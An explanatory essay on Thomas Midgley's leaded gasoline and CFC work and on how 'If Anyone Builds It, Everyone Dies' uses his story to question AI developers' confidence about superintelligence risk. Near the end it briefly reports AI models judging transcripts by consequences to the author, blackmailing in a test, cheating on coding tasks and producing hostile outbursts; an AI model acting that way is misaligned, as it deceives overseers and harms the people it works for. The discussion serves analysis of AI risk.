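# Thomas Midgley, leaded gasoline and CFCs as a warning about AI in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

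## What Midgley did, and what was known at the time

Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944) was the General Motors engineer behind leaded gasoline and the first commercial CFC refrigerants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use his story as a warning about artificial intelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence (AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task) would kill everyone.

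Midgley studied mechanical engineering at Cornell, taught himself chemistry, and from 1916 worked at General Motors (GM) under Charles Kettering, who ran the company's research. The American Chemical Society honored him for leaded gasoline and CFCs, giving him its highest medal in 1941 and making him its president in 1944. Polio had paralyzed his legs in 1940, and he died four years later in a rig of ropes and pulleys that he had designed to lift himself out of bed. The coroner ruled his death a suicide, though popular accounts usually call it an accident.

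### Knock and the search for an additive

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Squeezing harder, which engineers call raising the compression, gets more work out of the same fuel. But at high compression the fuel tends to ignite at the wrong moment, making a noise called knock. Knock reduces efficiency and damages the engine, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. Kettering later told a meeting on leaded gasoline, recorded in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), that cars of the day used about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline and that engines with higher compression could improve on that by at least half.

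Midgley's team looked for a fuel additive that would stop knock. Iodine worked at a dose of about 3 percent and aniline, a chemical used in making dyes, at about 2 percent, but neither was available in large enough quantities. Compounds of selenium and tellurium also worked. The researchers then went through the elements by atomic weight, noticed that the heavy ones tended to work best, and turned to lead "almost as a last resort," in Kettering's words. On December 9, 1921, they found that tetraethyl lead (TEL), a liquid that dissolves in gasoline, stopped knock at a dose of roughly one part in 1,300. Kettering called it forty or fifty times more effective than anything they had tried, but by his own figures, it was about 26 times as effective as aniline and 39 times as effective as iodine.

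GM already knew of another remedy, ethanol (ordinary grain alcohol), which has the same effect when it makes up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) uses company papers to show that Kettering and Midgley had studied it since 1916, and that Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 memo. TEL was the better business because two to four grams treated a gallon for about a penny, and GM held the patent on it. GM did not control alcohol blends, which drivers in some two dozen other countries were already using. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

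Kovarik is not neutral on ethanol. He had written two books on biofuels before he took up this history, according to his dissertation, *The Ethyl Controversy* (1993). Supply was also a real problem. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in 1925, so a 10 percent blend everywhere would have taken about 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year. Still, the memos are GM's own, and they contradict Midgley's claim to the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that TEL was "the only material available" for the purpose.

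### The warnings, 1922 to 1924

By 1922, physicians had been describing lead poisoning in miners, printers and smelter workers for centuries. The plan to burn lead in every car was new, and scientists objected to it before leaded gasoline went on sale.

Rosner and Markowitz (1985) reconstruct the correspondence in *A 'Gift of God'?*. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health." He reported that early production had already caused several serious cases of poisoning, and thought it highly probable that lead oxide dust would hang in the air near the ground on busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on industry for the data.

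In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that part-owned GM, whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that the companies had given the question "very serious consideration" and, although they had no experimental data, were confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Midgley and Kettering also received private warnings from Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale; Reid Hunt at Harvard; Robert Wilson at MIT; and Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on TEL for years. Kovarik reports that Kraus called it "a creeping and malicious poison."

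In 1923, the year leaded gasoline went on sale under the brand name Ethyl, Midgley took a long vacation in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to run tests that exposed animals to exhaust from engines running on leaded gasoline. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. But by June 1924 GM had obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters in case the letters leaked.

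Meanwhile, men had begun to die in the plants that made and handled the concentrated additive, in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey. The disaster that made the newspapers happened at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery, near Elizabeth, New Jersey. DuPont engineers who visited in September 1924 had found the safety precautions there "grossly inadequate." Between October 26 and 30, according to Rosner and Markowitz, five of the 49 men in the TEL unit died and 35 more suffered tremors, palsies and hallucinations. Some victims snatched at imaginary insects. Published death tolls for the individual plants differ, but Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, puts the total at 17 or more.

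On October 30 Midgley faced reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters in New York. He washed his hands in TEL, dried them on a handkerchief, held a bottle of it under his nose, and said he would be taking no chance if he did the same every day. He blamed the injuries on workers who ignored instructions. The demonstration was a poor experiment, since a brief exposure shows little about a poison that builds up in the body. It was also hard to reconcile with his statement to the press that men at a different plant had failed to appreciate "the dangers of constant absorption of the fluid by their hands and arms."

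New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines released its findings the day after the press conference and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote." Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect.

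The critics made mistakes too. Henderson told reporters that a car with engine trouble on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause "mania" in people nearby. The concentrate at Bayway posed that danger, but motorists were buying fuel that contained about one part of it in 1,300. Henderson later made a better argument about small doses over many years.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming brought industry, labor and public health experts together in Washington on May 20, 1925. He told them that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over TEL, even if it proved harmful. Production had stopped at the beginning of the month at the Ethyl company's request, and the company now promised to keep leaded gasoline off the market until scientists had settled the question.

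Kettering based his argument on fuel supply. He said consumption would rise from 12 billion gallons that year to 15 billion the next, and the industry had to get more work out of each gallon or build much smaller engines. He conceded that alcohols and certain other fuels allowed high compression without knock, but said most American gasoline did not. Nobody asked him why refiners could not blend the two, although his own laboratory used gasoline with 40 percent benzol (benzene) as its standard of comparison. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

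Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist whom GM had brought in after the deaths at Dayton, supplied the industry's medical evidence. He said that about 60 men had shown symptoms in the history of that plant. Since August 1924, he said, with better ventilation, automatic machinery, gas masks and regular examinations, there had been 18 cases, counting even the slightest, and no deaths. He also reported having demonstrated that TEL passes through the skin. Midgley had washed his hands in it seven months earlier. Midgley now called TEL more "treacherous" than dangerous, because the usual signs of lead poisoning appeared only after serious harm, and he said that safety depended on "careful discipline of our men."

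Hamilton granted much of this, but it concerned only the factory. She objected that lead is a slow, cumulative poison whose symptoms are easy to miss, and that cars would spread it everywhere. A company could supervise a plant, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She knew of no lead trade that even careful employers had made entirely safe. She also refused to believe that only TEL could stop knock, and pointed to British aircraft makers, who in 1916 were coating their planes with a solvent that poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. Britain was desperate for planes, yet its chemists found a substitute within about a year. Kovarik, citing the unpublished memoir of a GM researcher who was present, recounts a hallway exchange in which Hamilton called Kettering a murderer and he offered to double her salary if she could name one better additive.

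Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a consultant for the Ethyl company, argued that if the fuel were harmful, 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings. Henderson replied that not one good physician in a thousand would recognize a mild case of poisoning by inhaled TEL. He had seen the same thing in the hat-making town of Danbury, Connecticut, where ordinary doctors failed to identify mercury poisoning in men whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. Henderson also predicted that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates that forecast to a speech of April 21, 1925, while Rosner and Markowitz place it at the conference.

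Hamilton and Henderson were in the minority. Most of the public health officials present wanted strong proof of harm before a ban, and the president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for one. Both camps accepted that the evidence was thin, but they disagreed about whether harm or safety had to be proved. Henderson wrote to an official who worked on the Bureau of Mines study that nobody should introduce such a substance for general use "until it is proved harmless."

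### What the committee could and could not see

The conference asked Cumming to appoint an expert committee. The US Public Health Service lists seven members, including Reid Hunt, who had privately warned GM in 1922. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (US Public Health Service, 1926) contains the committee's report and the investigation it was based on.

The investigators examined 252 people in Dayton and Cincinnati. They compared 77 drivers who had used leaded gasoline for up to two years with 36 who had not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who did not. The other 61 worked in two plants with heavy lead dust and served as a reference for serious exposure. Some subjects had stippled red blood cells, a sign of lead in the body, and some had stored slight amounts of lead, but the investigators found no clear clinical poisoning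 from the fuel. In January 1926, after about seven months' work, the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline," provided that regulations governed its distribution and use.

This design could have caught a fast or dramatic effect but had little chance of catching a slow one. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for less than three years, so nobody in the study had long exposure, and the groups were too small to reveal a modest rise in a common disease. The subjects were working adults, so the study provided no evidence about children. The streets of 1925 were also unlike those of a country where nearly every car burned leaded gasoline. The committee relied on an Ethyl company test to assess the general public's exposure, and that test suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. The test used a research engine run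 for only 1,000 hours, and Kovarik notes that independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than Hunt had estimated from it.

The committee members knew most of this. They wrote that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body causes "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character," and they urged Congress to pay for continued study under the Surgeon General. Industry paid for the research instead, and Kehoe directed much of it.

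### The harm from leaded gasoline

In the mid-1970s, just as the United States began to phase lead out of gasoline, the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. In the early 1990s health authorities lowered the threshold for lead poisoning in children to 10, so the average child of 1976 would have had lead poisoning by the later standard. Paint, food and water contributed some of that lead, and blood tests cannot easily separate the sources.

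Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben published the best-known estimate of lost intelligence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They combined national blood surveys with census data and records of leaded gasoline use, then applied published estimates of how much a given blood lead level lowers IQ. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person on average. The surveys begin only in 1976, so they had to infer childhood exposure for people born earlier from gasoline consumption. Both that step and the IQ estimates make the total uncertain.

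The scale of the harm is well supported, but any exact number of deaths is much less certain. Kovarik cites a 2010 United Nations Environment Programme assessment for close to 1.1 million deaths and economic losses of $2.4 trillion a year worldwide. His footnote doesn't give the method, and its wording leaves some doubt whether "per year" applies to the deaths. Nobody can count such deaths directly, because a heart attack that lead helped to cause looks like any other. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) describes the toll more loosely, as diminished intelligence and disordered behavior in millions of children, and premature deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults.

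### The refrigerant

Midgley's other famous product, CFCs, began as a safety measure. Home refrigerators of the 1920s cooled by evaporating ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three were toxic, and methyl chloride could also form an explosive mixture with air. A leak could injure or kill a family. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and Kettering wanted a replacement for these gases. In a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, he recalled that the new gas had to be non-flammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and inexpensive.

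EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* dates the invention of the refrigerant to early 1930, and Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) also gives 1930, though some histories date the work to the late 1920s. Midgley worked with two chemists, Albert Henne and Robert McNary. They began thinking about fluorine because of a misprint in a reference table, which gave carbon tetrafluoride a boiling point suitable for a refrigerator when the true figure was more than 100 degrees Celsius lower. They settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, a molecule with one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. It is a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, and GM and DuPont sold it as Freon. The team made a few grams and put them in a closed chamber with a guinea pig, which was unharmed. A second batch killed a second guinea pig because an impurity in one of the ingredients had produced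 a poison, which a simple washing step removed.

The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts made the first CFC around 1890, as Die Kälte's *Siebzig Jahre Sicherheit, Teil 2* records, though many accounts, including Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?*, credit Midgley. Midgley's team worked from Swarts's data and found a use for the gas and a practical way to make it.

At the American Chemical Society's annual meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled the gas and breathed it out over a candle, which went out. (EBSCO places this at an award ceremony in 1937.) He had given a similar demonstration with TEL, but this one did show what he claimed, that the gas does not burn and that a person can breathe some of it without being poisoned. DuPont's own toxicity tests supported this.

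Those tests covered the hazards of the old refrigerants, but they could not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Physicists had identified the layer in 1913, although some popular accounts say nobody knew it existed. But nobody had a reason to connect it with refrigerators. CFCs were attractive because they are so stable. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift upward until intense ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. Scientists first proposed this in 1974, thirty years after Midgley's death. By then, annual production of Freon 12 alone had reached 473,000 tons.

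The 2022 review of leaded gasoline treats the two products as a single error, the adoption of a promising technology without regard for its consequences. That criticism fits lead, because a chemist described how people would be exposed before the first sale, and Midgley himself answered the Surgeon General's inquiry about it. The argument that followed was over how much lead would do harm and who had to prove it. But with CFCs, Midgley's team looked for the dangers known at the time and correctly found none, and there is no record of anyone warning them about damage to the ozone layer.

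## How the book uses Midgley

### The thesis and Chapter 12

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied superintelligence since the early 2000s, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques," everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Developers start with billions of random numbers, and an automated process adjusts each one slightly, over and over, until the system gives useful answers, so no one writes the rules for its behavior. Nobody can read the finished numbers well enough to tell what the system would pursue if it had more power than it had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to differ from human interests and humanity to lose any conflict with something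 far more intelligent. They think researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, the task of matching an AI's aims to what its makers or humanity want, and they want an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

Midgley's story comes after that case, at the opening of Chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist." *Resources for Chapter 12*, a page by the book's authors, says the chapter covers how scientists, engineers and policymakers talk about the danger from AI, and what benefits they imagine could outweigh the risks they acknowledge. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from this part of the book that fits the chapter's title. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, advises governments that the chance of AI destroying humanity is at least 10 percent, but has said he thinks it is over 50.

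*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* notes that every chapter opens with a parable. Some are invented, such as one about alchemists, while Midgley's is real history. SuperSummary mentions only leaded gasoline in the Midgley parable, but a member of the reading group in Johnson (2026), *AI Book Club recording of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* also remembered Freon. An AI-generated write-up of that discussion describes Midgley as "oblivious" to the consequences of both products. That description does not fit lead, since Midgley had answered the Surgeon General's inquiry about public health before the first sale.

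Yudkowsky and Soares describe Midgley differently in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay in the book's online supplement, where they write that he poisoned himself "with the same lead he insisted was safe." The word "insisted" implies that he had heard someone say it wasn't. The essay does not mention CFCs, and the accusation would not fit them. The book's other use of the CFC history is hopeful. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares count ozone depletion among the crises that humanity has dealt with effectively.

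According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the chapter's theme is that history is full of "catastrophic risk being minimised and ignored," with examples from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site on the psychology of ethical decisions, adds the Titanic. The book uses Chernobyl and the Titanic to show how people behave once a disaster is under way. When authorities have insisted that something cannot happen, people "have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun." Lead did its damage over decades rather than in a single event, and Midgley's case concerns an earlier stage, when a product's makers are deciding what to believe about it.

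### The argument from Midgley

*Making Sense of the Death Race* starts with a question the authors expect many readers to ask: if superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, why is anyone trying to build it? The question implies an argument that building it is safe. AI developers know the technology better than anyone, they and their families would be exposed to its effects, and they are going ahead, so presumably it will not kill them.

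The book uses Midgley's career to answer that argument. He was a gifted engineer with a great deal to gain, and despite the private warnings he kept believing, or at least saying, that the public was safe. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in a 2025 Modern Wisdom podcast interview, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, where he discussed leaded gasoline alongside cigarettes. He argued that people in both industries did enormous harm for comparatively small gains, after first convincing themselves that they were doing no harm. In the book, he and Soares cite Upton Sinclair's observation that people struggle to understand a fact when their pay depends on not understanding it.

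The argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, which makes it more useful against AI developers who are plainly sincere. Midgley is an awkward example of sincerity, because he told the American Chemical Society that TEL was the only material available even though his own memos discussed alcohol. The best evidence that he believed TEL was safe is that he washed his hands in it in front of reporters the year after his own lead poisoning.

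The supplement gives three more examples of scientists who may have harmed themselves through their work or their errors. Max Valier, an Austrian who built rocket-powered vehicles, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy and, the authors write, suffered mercury poisoning that drove him partly insane, though that diagnosis is disputed. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer might not be causal. He smoked, and he died of colon cancer, which the authors say is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers. They see a "statistically decent chance" that his mistake killed him. Their figure implies a roughly 28 percent chance that smoking caused his cancer, because if smokers get 139 cases for every 100 among similar non-smokers, smoking accounts for 39 of the 139.

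These men do not all illustrate the same failing. Valier died of a hazard that any rocket builder could see, and the book leaves him out when it names the scientists who "deluded themselves." Four cases chosen from three centuries cannot establish how common such delusion is, but even rare cases disprove the claim that people never endanger themselves through misplaced confidence.

Midgley's two public demonstrations illustrate the point more clearly than the other three lives. He exposed himself to TEL in 1924 and to a CFC a few years later, with equal showmanship. The CFC was as harmless to people directly exposed to it as he made it look, but TEL was not. An onlooker who knew only that he was willing to try both could not have told which was safer. Neither demonstration could have revealed the harm that mattered most, which was to children near busy roads for TEL and to the ozone layer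 for CFCs.

A maker's confidence is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that makers are confident about 95 of every 100 safe products and 80 of every 100 dangerous ones. Someone who thinks a new product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then learns that its maker is confident, should raise their estimate of the chance that it is safe from 50 to only 54 percent. If makers were confident about just 20 of every 100 dangerous products, the estimate should rise to 83 percent. Confidence is informative only if makers tend to lose it when their products are dangerous, and money, pride and years of work all make that less likely.

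Midgley's example undercuts developers' confidence as a reason to think AI is safe, but it doesn't show that AI is deadly, because the makers of safe products are confident too. Yudkowsky accepted this in the Modern Wisdom interview, where he treated the builders' motives as separate from whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Ethics Unwrapped also separates the two questions. Its reviewers decline to judge the book's claims about extinction, but they agree that self-serving bias and optimism are driving developers forward recklessly.

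### Developers who admit the danger

Midgley, Fisher and Newton persuaded themselves that something dangerous was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the story "isn't quite so simple" with AI companies, because many of the people in charge say openly that the technology could kill everyone, yet they keep building it.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* collects their statements. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization," and concluded that there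 was a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. The former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence said more than 10 percent and less than 90. The estimates are not directly comparable, because Legg was asked about extinction, while Amodei's wording would also cover a disaster that most people survived. All four acknowledged far more danger than Midgley did in his assurances to the Surgeon General.

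*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore offers several other explanations for why such people continue. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that it was coming whether he took part or not and that he would "rather be a participant." Others have grown used to the odds of disaster. Some have a favorite idea that seems to make the technical problem easy. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract without feeling them, and they quote a line saying that AI will probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great companies." They admit that much of this is guesswork about other people's minds.

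A footnote in the book gives a better precedent than Midgley for people growing used to a known risk. From the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate held steady for more than two decades. Anesthetists knew the figure and studied it, but they had come to regard it as normal because it compared well with the rest of surgery. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and, according to the book, cut deaths by a factor of one hundred.

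Different arguments might persuade a developer who denies a danger and one who admits it. Better evidence of harm could, in principle, have persuaded Midgley, or at least the officials who relied on him. A developer who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more has accepted the warning. The dispute is then over whether anyone may run such a risk, and whether one company's restraint would achieve anything if its rivals carried on.

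By the 1925 conference, Midgley admitted that TEL was hazardous in the factory but claimed that good management could control the hazard, and he denied that the public was at risk. An AI executive who calls the technology dangerous but trusts the company's safeguards has something in common with Midgley's position at the conference, though not with his earlier demonstration of washing his hands in TEL.

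### The comparison with bridges

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the admitted risks with the standards of ordinary engineering. They write that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. If someone forecast a 10 to 25 percent chance that a bridge would kill even one person, the government would close it at once.

Under the engineers' standard, fewer than one in 100,000 bridges should fail seriously in half a century. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit, and Legg's range of 5 to 50 percent is 5,000 to 50,000 times. The stakes also differ, because a falling bridge kills the people on or under it, while Amodei was talking about civilization.

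Amodei's range is a guess, so the ratio of 10,000 between it and the bridge figure doesn't measure anything. Engineers calculate a bridge's chance of failure from measured loads and the known strength of materials, and they have thousands of earlier bridges to learn from. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and Amodei's range has no comparable method behind it. The range also has no time period, while the bridge standard covers fifty years.

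Yudkowsky and Soares respond in another footnote that an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and that engineers who have only hunches about whether their project will cause a catastrophe should worry people more. The first point is right, and even if Amodei's lower figure were a hundred times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 1,000, still a hundred times the limit for a bridge. It would have to be 10,000 times too high for AI to meet that limit.

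That makes the comparison good evidence about the developers' conduct, since by their own estimates they are accepting a risk that no established branch of engineering would tolerate. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because it starts from the developers' guesses. It also leaves out the benefits. AI developers hope for cures and prosperity on a scale that they think could justify more risk than a bridge, which saves a town a detour. The comparison doesn't settle how much more risk would be justified, or who should decide.

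The authors think the guesses are too low. They compare Amodei to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses other engineers' letters about specific faults in the design, and puts the chance of any trouble at 20 percent "at worst." The book makes a similar complaint about plans such as having AI solve the alignment problem, which it says "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem." Transformer's *Book Review* singles out this passage as incisive.

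### What developers said in 2026

AI companies kept making optimistic statements after the book came out. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s. The benefits of electricity they list include refrigeration, the business for which Midgley developed CFCs.

But developers also began asking for ways to stop. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In another statement that year, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop." In November, Pachocki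 proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on November 30. They proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their post at more length. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and that even a perfectly aligned AI might be dangerous because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

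Altman and Brockman were warning about the technology their company is trying to build, whereas Midgley reassured reporters in 1924. A manufacturer's warning would normally deserve more trust than a reassurance, because it goes against the manufacturer's interest. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these warnings went against the founders' interest. They suspect that around 2015, talk of a world-ending technology helped AI founders win attention and tens of millions of dollars.

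Critics have also compared the policy proposals of OpenAI's leaders with their political spending. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on an earlier set of the company's policy ideas. Calvin considered them a real improvement and liked the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry and whose major donors include Brockman.

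*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* had already cautioned governments about plans that depend on the companies' agreement. It raises the concern that any plan needing Altman's "Yes" is probably the wrong plan, and it predicts that the right ones will draw loud objections from the heads of AI companies. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but applied strictly, it would treat every concession by a company as evidence against that concession.

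The Ethyl company's suspension of sales in May 1925 is a closer precedent for OpenAI's November proposal. Ethyl actually stopped selling, while OpenAI has so far only proposed limits. But Ethyl could resume sales after a short study that had little chance of detecting slow harm. Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety and alignment techniques grows. If the companies judge that for themselves, the limits will depend on their own confidence, which Midgley's story gives people reason to distrust.

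## Objections that lead and AI are different kinds of case

Few published critics discuss the Midgley passage itself. Three of ten sampled reviews bring it up, and none of them objects to it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, the pseudonymous blogger cipher disliked much of the book but thought this was "a good point about certainty." The blogger reports that page 197 uses both leaded gasoline and CFCs, takes them as a warning against complacency, and admits to having been complacent about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's review retells the lead story as one of clear warning signs without definitive proof. An unsigned review in India's World says the book "lands hardest" on the question of why societies race ahead despite the risk, and gives Midgley as the example. The Guardian mentions leaded petrol only in passing and counters with failed predictions of doom.

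The case against the comparison comes instead from the history of lead, complaints about the book's parables in general, and an essay on AI and leaded gasoline that predates the book.

### A known poison

People knew that lead was poisonous long before Midgley worked with it. A European Environment Agency history of leaded petrol traces the first account of lead's effects on the nervous system to Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army. By the end of 1924, tetraethyl lead had also killed workers at several plants. Yudkowsky and Soares have no similar record of harm from superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

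No reviewer in the sample makes this objection to the Midgley passage, but Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, raises a similar objection to the book's comparison with nuclear weapons. Kraus writes that historical analogies are informative but risk mistaken parallels, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Kraus contrasts nuclear weapons, which evolved from lethal explosives, with superintelligence, whose ancestors have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants.

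CFCs are the best reply to the objection that lead, unlike AI, had a known mechanism of harm and actual victims. Anyone who required both before worrying would have approved Freon in 1930. The example shows that a product isn't safe just because nobody has yet seen it do harm. It doesn't suggest that AI is dangerous, though, since nearly every harmless product also starts out with no evidence against it.

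The evidence on lead was also less complete in 1925 than it looks now. Physicians knew what lead did to factory workers, but Hamilton and Henderson had to extrapolate from those workers to people on the street, and the Surgeon General's committee then found no clear poisoning among drivers. People who warn about superintelligence are extrapolating too, from existing models to much more capable ones. But Hamilton's extrapolation was smaller, because she was reasoning about the effects of the same metal on the human body, at a lower dose over a longer time. Nobody can say with similar confidence which features of today's models a superintelligence would share.

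Today's models can at least be studied. Andrew Miller describes one experiment in a preface he had added by September 2026 to his *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first published in November 2025. Anthropic had its models grade transcripts, and they judged positively about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author punished, but 3 percent of the time when told that a positive judgment would. The transcripts were identical, so the models were responding to what would happen to the author and not just to the quality of the work.

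A contributor to the online discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) argues that Anthropic's reports on its own models justify less and less assurance that the models are aligned. This is an outsider's interpretation. Assurance could also fall because the tests have become less informative, even if the models have not become worse.

The grading experiment falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction. The models showed leniency toward a stranger, which is hardly a sinister motive, and Miller does not report that they resisted correction or could overpower anyone. The deaths at Bayway proved that TEL could kill, whereas Anthropic's result shows only that a model's answers can depend on an outcome unrelated to the task. This supports an early step in the book's argument but not the later ones.

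### Stories and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book tells stories where it needs evidence. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't affect whether they are right. Their essay criticizes the book as a whole and doesn't mention Midgley.

The critics point to the chapter that explains why an AI's aims would differ from its makers'. It devotes roughly 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 to an invented company called Galvanic, and by their account it cites effectively no research on real models. They accept that nobody can produce evidence from a superintelligence that does not exist, but they want a theory that makes testable predictions about present systems.

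The book's online supplement lists real incidents, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler." Yudkowsky and Soares say these incidents are what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, and that such behavior is rare. One commenter on their essay thought this missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

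Another commenter defended arguing from theory, because some dangerous behavior may not appear until AIs are very capable, and insisting on seeing it first rules out an early warning. That is a fair answer to the demand for direct evidence, but it doesn't help an outsider tell a correct theory from a mistaken one. The optimists have a similar problem, because nobody has tested their methods on a superintelligence either.

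Collier, in *More Was Possible*, is harder to dismiss as an interested party, since she is seriously worried about superintelligent AI herself. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence." The book cites Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist in 2023, but leaves out that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. She also argues that the book's claim that humanity gets only one try depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book barely introduces. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap. Kraus shares Collier's doubt and sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful to stop.

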